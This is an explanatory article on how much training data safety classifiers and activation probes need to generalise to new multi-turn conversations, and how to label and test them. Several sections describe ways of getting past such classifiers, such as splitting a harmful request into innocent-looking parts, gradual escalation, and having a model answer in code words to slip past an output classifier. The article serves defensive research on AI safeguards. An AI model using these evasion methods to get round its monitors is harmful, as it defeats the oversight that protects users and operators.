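# How Much Training Data Safety Classifiers Need to Generalise to New Multi-Turn Conversations

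## What a safety classifier does and what makes a conversation new to it

A safety classifier is a model that predicts whether text from a conversation between a person and an AI system is harmful. It is also called a guardrail or guard model. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), most language models in production now run with two safety classifiers, one that checks the user's request before the model answers and another that checks the answer.

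A classifier learns from conversations, or parts of conversations, that a person or (often) another model has labelled as harmful or harmless. After release, it has to classify unlabelled conversations that may look quite different. Researchers use "generalisation" to mean how accurately it classifies these new conversations. Collecting more training data is the obvious way to improve generalisation, and the amount needed depends partly on how the classifier works.

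### Three designs

According to *Opir* (2026), the dominant design at present is a fine-tuned language model. Developers take a general-purpose model and train it further on labelled examples of the task. Alibaba's Qwen Team, for instance, started from chat models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The prompt contains the safety policy, the harm categories and the dialogue, and the model writes out a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a variant that frames every task as a yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and converts how likely the model is to answer "yes" rather than "no" into a score between 0 and 1.

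Such a classifier learns vocabulary, facts about the world and often dozens of languages during pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of unlabelled text. Much of what it learns in fine-tuning is where to draw the line between harmful and harmless. The Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set flipped some borderline test cases from unsafe to safe.

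A text encoder is a smaller kind of model that processes a whole passage at once, in both directions. A classification layer on top produces the score without generating any text. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned encoders of 150 and 400 million parameters. The smaller one processed about 245 replies a second, compared with 1.3 on the same hardware for Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter language-model guard. The loss in accuracy can be small. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana and colleagues (2026) report that their encoder scored within 1.7 points of the best guard they tested at classifying prompts, though it is 23 to 90 times smaller than the guards in the comparison. Like larger language models, encoders learn about language in pretraining, but they presumably store less knowledge about the world, so the labelled examples have to supply more.

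The third design, the activation probe, is a small classifier that takes as input the activations of the language model it monitors. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes a conversation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, leaving the language model unchanged. The simplest probe averages the activations over the conversation, takes a weighted sum and converts the result into a probability. Training sets only the weights in that sum. Because the monitored model computes its activations anyway, running the probe takes about a millionth of the compute of a separate language-model monitor.

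A probe is limited by its host model, because it can only pick out a distinction that the model's activations already carry in an accessible form. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes to tell whether a reply follows the user's instruction. With the same training conversations, the probes learned this from the activations of a 27-billion-parameter model but failed to learn it at all from those of a one-billion-parameter model.

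### Scores, thresholds and what they hide

All three designs can produce a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which a conversation counts as harmful. Suppose a classifier sorts a test set of 1,000 conversations as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful conversations the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71, which papers often print as 71.

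F1 depends on the mix of harmful and harmless conversations in the test set. With 9,900 harmless conversations instead of 900, the same 5% false-positive rate produces 495 false alarms and F1 drops to 0.24, although the classifier has not changed. F1 also depends on the threshold. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts controversial cases as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. On prompts from the Aegis benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter version scores 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode, but on the ToxicChat benchmark it scores 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses the better mode for each benchmark when it averages the model's scores, but an operator with unknown traffic cannot choose the mode this way.

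AUROC, which does not depend on a choice of threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. A classifier with an excellent AUROC can still have poor recall at any false-positive rate that users would tolerate. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best language-model monitor caught 55%.

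A classifier may also rank unfamiliar conversations well but, at its chosen threshold, flag too many or too few of them. The two encoders that Jeon and colleagues trained have almost the same AUROC, 0.939 and 0.929. They chose each encoder's threshold on validation data and then applied it to benchmarks absent from training. On those benchmarks, the smaller encoder had a recall of 58%, while the larger one had a recall of 85% but far more false alarms.

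### When no single message is harmful

Suppose a user spends an afternoon asking an assistant about a private person, with separate messages about the person's work, neighbourhood and habits. Each answer could come up in small talk, but together they may be enough to locate someone who does not want to be found.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) calls this conversational risk accumulation and defines it with two scores. The score *g* measures the risk of one turn alone, and *G* measures the risk of that turn together with everything before it. Risk accumulates when the conversation as a whole violates the policy, the highest *g* over all turns stays below the alarm threshold for single turns, and the highest *G* reaches the threshold for conversations. The definition depends on the scorers, so with a more accurate *g*, fewer conversations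 would meet it. The labelling scale in *TRACE* (2026) has a level for a similar situation, in which the turns so far make a harmful direction apparent but a helpful answer to the current message would still contain nothing harmful.

For a classifier that receives one message at a time, the evidence in such a conversation is simply missing, and no number of training examples puts it back. Jeon and colleagues gave their encoders only the last question and reply. The smaller encoder missed 30.5% of harmful replies to direct requests and 50.6% where the attacker had split the request into innocent-looking parts. The larger encoder missed just 11.6% of the latter, which seems to contradict the point until one looks at the set-up. In that attack the final message asks the model to combine its earlier answers, so the last reply contains the assembled result. The questions about the private person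 need no such final step. (The absolute miss rates deserve some caution in any case, because the test labels came from benchmarks that had judged the prompts and not the replies.)

### The classifiers of 2020

Early dialogue-safety classifiers were trained largely on single utterances, so they had little opportunity to learn from context. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) pretrained encoders of 256 and 622 million parameters on Reddit discussions, then fine-tuned them to recognise offensive language. For fine-tuning, they used about 150,000 Wikipedia comments, 8,000 examples that earlier researchers had collected for dialogue safety, and 16,000 that crowdworkers had written to fool a classifier.

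The smaller encoder reached F1 scores of 85.0, 90.7 and 80.4 for the unsafe class on held-out examples from these three sources. Xu and colleagues then tested it on conversations in which people tried to goad a chatbot into saying something offensive, and it scored 61.0. The larger encoder did no better, at 60.7. Adding 5,080 such conversations (69,274 utterances) to the larger encoder's training set raised its score to 80.8.

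Conversational context seems to explain only part of this result, because a version that Xu and colleagues trained on the same material cut down to single turns still reached 78.3. Whether single-turn data carries over therefore seems to depend heavily on which single turns it contains. The task was also to detect offensive language, which is often recognisable from a reply alone. The added conversations came from the same collection exercise as the test conversations, so the score of 80.8 measures performance on conversations similar to the training data.

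Llama Guard later replaced the small encoder with a language model that checks both prompts and replies against a written list of risks. WildGuard, a later model of the same type, also checks whether the reply is a refusal, which matters because the same prompt can lead to a refusal or a harmful answer.

### Seven ways to be new

The 2020 classifier's score fell to 61.0 on conversations that differed from Wikipedia comments in several ways: people were talking to a machine, they were trying to provoke it, and the text was dialogue. The score alone doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the drop. It is useful to distinguish at least seven kinds of newness, because a classifier can handle one and fail on another.

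- Attack strategy is the way a user tries to obtain harmful output. Generalising here means recognising a familiar aim behind an unfamiliar approach, for example gradual escalation when the training data held only role-play. The gap between direct and split-up requests in the work of Jeon and colleagues is no measure of this, because their training data contained both; a test of novelty has to leave a strategy out.

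- With a new harm category, the approach may be familiar and the subject is not. *Shieldstral* reports an F1 of 91.3 on 52 categories from a scheme designed separately from the training categories, some of them entirely absent from training. The classifier receives each category as a written question, so the test measures whether it can apply a new definition. A classifier with a fixed list of categories has nowhere to put one.

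- Length spreads the evidence over more turns, and a long conversation may overrun the amount of text that a classifier processes (Checkervarty capped it at 1,024 tokens). A classifier also has to avoid treating length itself as a sign of harm. In the version of CoSafe, a collection of multi-turn attacks, that Mishra and colleagues examined, every harmful conversation has three user messages and every harmless one has one, so merely counting messages gives an AUROC of 1.0.

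- For language, the same content should get the same verdict in translation. WildGuard scores 74.5 on English replies and 44.4 on Arabic ones in the comparison that *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives, while the largest Qwen3Guard model in strict mode scores 78.4 and 77.2. Arabic makes up nearly 5% of Qwen3Guard's training data.

- Source means who or what wrote the conversations. Mishra and colleagues found that a small Llama Guard 3 model had an AUROC of about 1.0 on synthetic conversations, which a language model had helped to write, and 0.695 on a set with human-written attacks. The smallest Qwen3Guard model barely moved, at 0.997. The attacks in that second set come from one collection and the harmless chats from another, so part of a high score could reflect the difference between the collections.

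- A change of user population alters how people phrase harmless things as well as harmful ones. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that widely used hate-speech datasets associate features of African American English with toxicity. They also cite a study in which people used almost thirty times as much profanity with a chatbot as with another person. Success here means similar error rates for each group, which a good overall average can conceal.

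- Input format is the last. The same harmful aim can appear as a prompt, a reply, a conversation or the log of an AI agent using tools. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, took 1,000 safety cases, rewrote each in several of these formats and fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard model on the result. F1 rose by 45 points on average over three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies. The training set did include agent logs, though, so for the agent benchmark the novelty lay in how the log was laid out.

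### Tens of examples or millions

Published training sets differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred thousand. At the small end, probes for two of the three concepts that Checkervarty studied nearly reached their best performance with 80 synthetic conversations. WildGuard's training set had 92,000 labelled examples, according to *Protect* (2025). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports a training set of more than 1.19 million examples, which is no longer the largest.

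| Classifier | Design | Training items | What one item is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes of Checkervarty | Activation probe | 10 to 590 | A synthetic two-turn conversation |
| Guard of Pham and colleagues | Fine-tuned language model | 1,000 | A safety case in several formats |
| WildGuard, as counted in *Protect* | Fine-tuned language model | 92,000 | A labelled example |
| Encoders of Jeon and colleagues | Text encoder | 563,216 | A prompt with one model's reply |
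| English guard of Lenin and colleagues | Fine-tuned language model | 584,575 | A reply with a label for each token |
| Qwen3Guard, from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Fine-tuned language model | Over 1.19 million | A labelled prompt or reply |
| Shieldstral, from *Shieldstral* | Fine-tuned language model | About 54.1 million | A text or image paired with a question |

The third column doesn't show how much data a classifier needs, because the figures count different things and the classifiers had different amounts of earlier training. Shieldstral's developers paired the same text with many different questions and duplicated some pairs under new wording, so its 54.1 million pairs contain far fewer distinct texts. Jeon and colleagues produced their 563,216 pairs by running 9,968 source prompts through 16 models and several attack strategies. Pham and colleagues started from Qwen3Guard,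 which had already been trained on 1.19 million cases, and added 1,000.

The figure of 80 conversations comes from an experiment that varied the size of the training set and recorded where the improvement levelled off. The total for a released model is only the amount its developers used, and doesn't show how well the model would have performed if trained on a tenth of the data.

A large training set also doesn't guarantee that a classifier learns the intended task. Lenin and colleagues first trained their classifier on 478,532 replies, and 98% of the unsafe ones were harmful from the first token. The classifier could therefore do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the reply. When they gave it pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. They then trained it further on 106,043 replies meant to correct this and other errors, and averaged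 the weights of the old and new versions. Average F1 over six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

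## Turning conversations into labelled training examples

A count of training examples is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one example. If a user sends ten messages and an assistant answers each one, a developer can label the whole conversation once, label each of the user's messages, or label each reply. The developer can also cut the conversation after each reply and label the ten resulting prefixes, each of which runs from the first message to the cut. The same text therefore adds either one example or ten to the training set, depending on the labelling method.

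| What receives the label | What the classifier reads | What the annotator decides | Examples from ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user message | The message and everything before it | Whether this message signals a risk | 10 |
| Each reply | The reply and everything before it | Whether this reply is harmful | 10 |
| Each prefix | The conversation up to the cut | Whether the conversation is harmful so far | 10 |
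| The whole conversation | All of it | Whether there is harm anywhere | 1 |

Two of these labels can differ even when they are based on the same text. For example, if a user makes a threat in the fourth message and withdraws it in the sixth, the sixth message is harmless, but the prefix that ends there contains a threat.

The right choice depends on how the operator uses the verdict. Someone who reviews accounts at the end of the day can work with one verdict per conversation, while a system that interrupts harmful replies needs a verdict during the conversation. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) connects the two by computing a score after each message. The score is the probability, given the messages so far, that the conversation is a jailbreak (an effort to get a model past its safety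 rules). The detector flags the conversation at the first message where the score reaches the threshold.

### Attempts and successes

An attempt label means that the user tried to obtain something harmful, while a success label means that the assistant supplied it. Hu and colleagues warn that datasets of multi-turn jailbreaks differ in which of these they label, so a developer who merges two collections without checking may train the classifier on refused requests that are labelled harmful in one and harmless in the other. The input also has to match the label. Hu and colleagues drop the assistant's final message before classifying a conversation, which suits an attempt label but can remove the only evidence for a success label.

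Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how much the two labels differ, though only for single prompts. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and had another language model judge whether each reply complied with a malicious intent. The prompts' original labels called 53% of them malicious, but only 3.66% of the 41,944 prompt-reply pairs contained a harmful reply. The two labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs, barely more than expected by chance. Part of the gap arises because, in two of the four prompt collections, "malicious" means an attempt to override the model's instructions, and a model can obey such a prompt without writing anything harmful.

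The choice of label also changes how many useful examples a set of prompts yields. Attempt labels would have given 5,000 training examples, 2,600 of them malicious. Success labels gave 34,946 examples from the same prompts, but only about 1,290 were harmful. Whether a prompt yields a harmful example also depends on which model answers it. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one model, 159 did so from exactly one and only 18 from all seven.

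A classifier that predicts success labels needs to see the reply. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on prompts with replies and measured the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. It scored 0.885 with the reply and 0.052 without it, where random scores would get about 0.04. Four other classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.71 with the reply and between 0.38 and 0.51 from the prompt alone. All five were trained on prompts and replies together, so a classifier trained only on prompts might lose less when the reply is left out. Classifiers can often predict the label before the reply is complete. With the first 30% of the reply, these five reached about 85 to 95% of their full-reply score.

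### One conversation, ten prefixes

A classifier that has to flag a conversation before it ends must be trained on unfinished conversations, so developers train on prefixes, each of which runs from the opening message to the end of a given exchange. A conversation of *n* exchanges yields *n* prefixes, which together contain 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 exchanges of text. Ten exchanges become 55, and twenty become 210. The opening message appears in every prefix, while the last reply appears only in the longest. All the prefixes from a conversation still show the same user pursuing one aim in one way.

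Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, which arises when they interview several people from the same household. For estimating an average, such as an error rate on a test set, *m* observations from one group that have a correlation of ρ with each other are about as informative as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent observations. Ten prefixes with a correlation of 0.8 therefore count as about 1.2. The formula is only a loose guide to what a classifier learns, because prefixes can show it where the harm begins and whole conversations can't. But 10,000 prefixes from 1,000 conversations still contain only 1,000 stories, so a developer should keep all prefixes of a conversation on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the classifier can score well by recognising conversations it saw in training.

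Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) used at most two prefixes per conversation in *CompanionSafe*. They had ten language models play companion characters, such as a friend or a romantic partner, while another model played a user who put the character under pressure. A judge model then identified harmful replies, such as ones that manipulated or controlled the user. The prefix ending with the first harmful reply became an unsafe example, and the prefix one exchange shorter became a safe one. The two share nearly all their text, so a classifier can't tell them apart by topic. When the first reply in a conversation was harmful, there was no safe prefix to pair with it, so the set has 10,561 unsafe examples and only 7,142 safe ones.

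The training and test data together contain 17,703 examples from 10,561 failed conversations. These conversations came from 1,300 combinations of user, companion and scenario, about eight per combination on average, so the data cover at most 1,300 distinct situations.

The same experiment shows why a whole conversation's label can't be copied onto its prefixes. Of the seven-exchange conversations that became harmful, only 16% did so in the first reply, and 44% did so after the third. For each conversation in that 44%, copying the label would mark at least three harmless prefixes as harmful.

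After training on 16,846 of the examples, Llama Guard 3 had an accuracy of 73.5% and an F1 of 77.5 on the other 857. These figures imply that it caught about 74% of the unsafe prefixes and flagged about 27% of the safe ones. The false-positive rate is high partly because every safe example stops one exchange before something goes wrong, which makes the test hard. The method produces no examples from conversations that stayed harmless to the end, so the result can't be used to estimate how often the classifier would interrupt an ordinary chat. On AICompanionBench, a collection of real companion conversations, the training raised the model's F1 from 30.4 to 59.3.

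Other models usually identify the first harmful reply. *SafeDream* (2026) had three existing classifiers vote on each turn, and treated the earliest turn that a majority flagged as the point where the assistant gave in. It used the same threshold for the training labels and the evaluation. If the three classifiers miss the same kinds of harmful reply, the new classifier can learn to miss them too, and the evaluation will count those misses as correct.

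A prefix can also be labelled according to what happens later in the conversation. If a conversation turns harmful in its sixth turn and a developer labels the first five turns "harmful" for that reason, the classifier has to predict harm that hasn't happened yet. *PsychoPass* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4's recall on adversarial six-turn conversations fell from 24.2% to 15.9% when the last turn was removed. Missing the shortened conversations isn't necessarily an error for a model that judges content, since they may have been harmless up to that point. A classifier built on geometric features of the conversation lost less. Its AUROC fell from 0.697 with six turns to 0.648 with four, which is better than chance but a weak basis for interrupting a user.

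*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single label per exchange and handles shared openings through the training objective. Its activation probe scores a reply while the model is still writing it. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening, because the same text appears once with each label.

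They address this by weighting the error at each token. They average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens to get *z*, and give each position a weight proportional to exp(*z*/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. Low-scoring positions get almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without penalty even if the exchange later becomes harmful. A high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty. Fewer attacks got past the probe with both averaging and weighting than with either alone. Training on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges brought no improvement.

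### Reading replies in context

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's output without access to the input. People Anthropic paid to break the system found ways around this, for instance by having the model answer in code words, which look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the model's reply together with the conversation before it.

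The new system reused a classifier trained to judge inputs and let it read the replies as well. The classifier got no special training for this job, so the system needed no new kind of training example. It was also a larger language model than the old output classifier, so part of any improvement could come from its size rather than the added context.

The test was a bounty programme with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. Participants found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers (0.0187 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (0.0089 per thousand). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the exchange classifier cut successful attempts by more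 than half but used 50% more compute.

With so few successes, luck could explain much of the difference. If both systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 successes about one time in four. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. A later version of the system offers some evidence that the difference is real. In that version, a small exchange classifier passed only suspicious exchanges to a larger one, and participants found 5 attacks in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. But by then the underlying classifiers, the rewards and half of the questions had changed.

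The gain didn't come from flagging more of everything. In ordinary use, the older system refused 0.073% of traffic and the exchange classifier 0.038%.

### Removing the replies

Processing context takes computing time, and training on every prefix multiplies that time. In *Defensive M2S* ("multi-turn to single-turn"), Kim (2026) tried to avoid both by discarding the assistant's replies and combining all the user's messages into a single text. Kim compared three formats: a bulleted list, a numbered list and a Python-like code layout.

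The training set had 779 conversations, 385 unsafe and 394 safe, each with at least eight user messages and 10.6 on average. In compressed form they came to 169,153 tokens. Kim puts the conventional approach at 15.7 million tokens, 93 times as many, with 7.25 million for having a language model write the assistant's replies and 8.49 million for training on every prefix. Writing replies is necessary only when a dataset lacks them, and without that step the ratio is about 50. The prefixes of a conversation with 10.6 exchanges total about 5.8 times its length, so most of the remaining ratio comes from a roughly 5.8-fold saving from training on each conversation once and a roughly 9-fold saving from leaving out the replies. A developer could get the 5.8-fold saving while keeping the replies.

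Kim fine-tuned three existing guard models, each with about 8 billion parameters, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The main test was SafeDialBench, which contains 2,037 multi-turn attacks. The table gives the mean recall and standard deviation over the three runs.

| Classifier | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code-like layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% ± 14.3 | 24.1% ± 5.3 | 24.5% ± 4.8 | 17.2% ± 1.2 |
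| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% ± 1.3 | 67.6% ± 23.8 | 87.8% ± 8.7 | 82.9% ± 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% ± 0.0 | 93.8% ± 1.7 | 33.6% ± 2.7 | 30.6% ± 4.1 |

The abstract highlights Qwen3Guard's rise from 54.9% to 93.8%, using 173 tokens per test conversation instead of 3,231. That compressed version is the only one of the nine that beat its full-conversation counterpart. Llama Guard's recall fell from 75.1% to about 24% in its best compressed version.

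Qwen3Guard's recall is 60 percentage points higher when messages are marked with bullets than when they are numbered, which probably reflects sensitivity to formatting rather than a real difference in its ability to identify attacks. On full conversations, three separately trained versions of the model had exactly the same recall, 54.9%, which may mean that fine-tuning hardly changed their verdicts.

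A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so recall alone can't show why Qwen3Guard's recall rose. One Nemotron run on full conversations scored exactly 100%. Kim reports no false-positive rate for SafeDialBench, so the rise for Qwen3Guard could come from better recognition of attacks, a greater tendency to flag anything in a bulleted list, or both. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing on harmless conversations of similar length in the same format.

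False-positive rates are available only for a smaller test with 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations, and only for one training run of Llama Guard in each format. In that test, Llama Guard caught 98% of the attacks and flagged one or two of the harmless conversations. The same method missed three-quarters of the multi-turn attacks in another collection.

Kim also trained on a mixture of the three formats, which varied the presentation of the examples but used the same 779 conversations. Qwen3Guard's recall on bulleted lists fell from 93.8% to 31.4%. Results also varied widely between seeds. With full conversations, Llama Guard's three runs ranged from 65.8% to 91.5%. With a training set this small, a single run is weak evidence of whether a format or a labelling method is better.

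Leaving out the replies also limits what the label can mean. A classifier that reads only the user's messages can learn to recognise attempts, but it can't detect whether the assistant refused. Kim acknowledges that such a classifier would miss a model starting to comply.

### Small error rates in long conversations

A classifier that judges every message has more chances to wrongly flag a longer conversation. If it flags each harmless message with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, it flags at least one message in a harmless conversation of *n* messages with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With a false-positive rate of 0.5% per message, the probability for a 20-message conversation is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. To keep the rate for whole conversations at 0.5%, the classifier could flag only about 0.025% of harmless messages.

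Errors in real conversations are rarely independent. A novelist discussing a murder plot may set off the classifier ten times, while most other users never do. In the extreme case, where the errors fall on every message of the same few conversations, the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged stays at 0.5%. Only a test on whole harmless conversations can show where a particular classifier falls between 0.5% and the rate expected if errors were independent.

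Labelling single messages makes most sense when the system has to respond to each message as it arrives. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for mental-health support that reads each user message with the conversation before it and labels the message as safe, a sign of self-harm risk, or a sign of risk to other people. "Safe" includes accounts of past trauma and remarks such as "I'm drowning in work", which general-purpose guards often flag.

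The training data consisted of 5,812 user messages, 62.1% of them safe, from conversations in which one language model played a patient and another a therapist. The patient followed one of about 300 scenarios that the researchers wrote with advice from clinicians. The reported average length was 18.6 turns, so there were about 310 conversations if only the user's messages count as turns, or about 630 if both sides' messages do. Either way, the number of independent stories is a small fraction of the number of messages.

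Farinhas and colleagues had a language model label the messages five times and used the majority vote. They gave it all the user's messages at once, including later ones, so that the labels would take account of how the risk developed. In use, the classifier can't see later messages, so it can't reliably predict labels that depend on them.

For the test set, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three other psychologists labelled 1,134 user messages from 67 of these conversations. When labelling a message, they could see the earlier conversation but not later messages. By majority vote, they labelled 3.7% of the messages unsafe. The rate is much higher when counted by conversation, since 25.4% of the conversations contained at least one unsafe message.

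Farinhas and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on the 5,812 messages. The table compares the results. The false-positive rate is measured at the threshold that catches 90% of unsafe messages.

| Classifier | AUROC | False-positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters, strict mode | 0.953 | 15.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.970 | 6.6% |
| MindGuard, 4 billion parameters | 0.981 | 4.1% |
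| MindGuard, 8 billion parameters | 0.982 | 3.1% |

A few thousand labels from a few hundred conversations seem to have been enough to adapt a classifier already trained on more than a million examples. Some of the improvement over Qwen3Guard must come from the new definition of harm, because Qwen3Guard used its own fixed categories. Llama Guard, which had the clinical categories in its prompt, scored much closer to the adapted classifier.

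Even a false-alarm rate of 3.1% per message adds up over a conversation. If errors are independent, 41% of conversations with 17 harmless messages, about the average length in the test set, would have at least one false alarm. In this setting, a false alarm may mean that someone who mentions an old trauma gets a list of crisis hotlines instead of an answer.

The test has 1,134 labels but only about 42 unsafe messages, from 17 conversations, so the difference between 90% and 95% recall is two messages. The psychologists disagreed on about 64 messages, more than the majority labelled unsafe.

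Farinhas and colleagues then tested whole conversations, with simulated patients who moved gradually towards a crisis. The language model GLM-4.6, acting as therapist, failed to respond to the crisis in 25.1% of conversations without a classifier and in 7.6% with the smaller MindGuard model. But GLM-4.6 had also played the patients in the training conversations and labelled their messages, and it judged the outcome of this test, so any misjudgement it made could have affected both the training and the score. The psychologists' labels don't have this problem, so the small test set is stronger evidence than these simulations.

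## Testing on conversations unlike the training ones

Language models wrote MindGuard's training conversations, but psychologists wrote the test conversations, so the classifier couldn't score well just by recognising a language model's style. Larger tests often lack this advantage, though this one included only about 42 unsafe messages. If the test conversations closely resemble the training ones, the score approaches its maximum early, and adding more training data appears useless even if it would help with unfamiliar conversations.

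### Building the test first

A developer should design the test before collecting any training data, because the two are hard to separate later. If two language models write the training and test conversations from the same list of harmful requests, the two sets can overlap in content without sharing a single sentence. A developer who chooses the test after seeing some results may also unintentionally choose an easy one.

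The developer first writes down the claim that the test should support, then keeps out of training every conversation that would make the claim untrue. For instance, to claim that a classifier recognises role-play attacks without having seen any, the developer has to exclude all role-play attacks from training, whatever their subject or author.

| Left out of training | Claim that a good score supports | What can undermine the claim |
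|---|---|---|
| An attack strategy | The classifier recognises harm behind an unfamiliar approach | Training conversations that combine this strategy with another |
| A source | It works on text from other writers, generators or platforms | Two sources that share seed prompts or a generator |
| A harm category | It recognises harm on a subject absent from training | Overlapping categories, such as fraud and identity theft |
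| Long conversations | It works on conversations longer than those in training | An input limit that cuts long conversations to a familiar length |
| Everything after a date | It would have worked on later traffic | A base model whose pretraining text is newer than the date |

The hold-out by date comes closest to an operator's situation, since a classifier is trained on past conversations and used on later ones. It requires timestamped data, such as the ten months of harmless and jailbreak prompts in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025). But attacks, subjects and users can all change from one month to the next, so a lower score on later data doesn't show which change caused it. The other hold-outs are more useful for identifying the cause.

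Leaving out a group also makes the training set smaller. One strategy group accounts for half of the jailbreaks in Hu and colleagues' training data. A classifier trained without that group might do worse because it had never seen the strategy or because it had half as many jailbreaks to learn from. To tell these two causes apart, the developer can train a second classifier on a set of the same reduced size that includes the strategy, then test both on the same conversations.

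The next step is to remove duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find, and a similarity measure can find many paraphrases. Neither exact matching nor a similarity measure can reliably show that two conversations came from the same seed prompt, so the developer should record the seed and generator of every synthetic conversation and keep all conversations from one seed on the same side of the split between training and test data.

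*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) combines several of these steps for single prompts. It describes 18 collections used for training and nine kept out of training, with duplicates removed within and across collections. The nine supplied 10,327 harmless and 376 malicious test prompts. This separation holds only for the classifiers trained as part of that work. Outsiders cannot be sure that a collection is new to a guard model released by someone else unless its developer has published the training data.

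The harmless test conversations should come from real use where possible, be about as long as the attacks, and include some hard negatives, which are harmless conversations that resemble attacks. Otherwise the classifier can separate the two classes by length or by how polished the writing is.

Finally, the decision threshold has to come from separate data. An operator usually has plenty of ordinary traffic but no examples of unseen attacks. A realistic test therefore sets the threshold on harmless traffic alone, for example at the score that 1% of conversations exceed, and uses the held-out attacks only in the final test. Setting the threshold this way takes a fair amount of traffic. With 1,000 harmless conversations, only ten lie above a 1% threshold, and the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

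### Why a random split overstates generalisation

In a random split, the developer pools all the data and draws the test examples at random, so each large source, strategy and generator appears in both training and test data. The score is a legitimate estimate of performance on more examples from the same pool, but not of performance on new kinds of conversation.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared probes' performance on familiar and unfamiliar data collections, mostly using single prompts. The data came from 18 public collections with about 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious. Fomin trained activation probes on Llama-3.1-8B and first tested them in the usual way, splitting the data at random into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. The AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin instead left out one whole collection at a time, trained on the others and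 tested on the missing one, the AUROC over all predictions was 0.912. The share of harmful-harmless pairs that the probe ranked the wrong way round therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other host models, the AUROC also fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The likely reason is that the collections are easy to tell apart. A second probe, trained to identify which collection an example came from, was right 89% of the time. Six of the collections were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a probe can label their examples correctly just by recognising the collection. For instance, it could learn to label anything resembling an email from the Enron archive as harmless.

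The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In a related type of probe, Fomin identified the features that seemed to depend on particular collections and removed them, but the score hardly changed, perhaps because other features carried the same information. The gap also appeared on five collections with a reasonable mixture of both labels, where accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the probe hadn't trained on the collection.

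Part of the drop in AUROC may come from combining scores from different probes. A differently trained probe scored each left-out collection, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for two collections to 0.73 for another. A score of 0.3 could therefore mean different things in different collections, and the combined AUROC counts this mismatch as poor ranking. An operator using one threshold for varied traffic would have a similar problem, so the lower figure is still more relevant.

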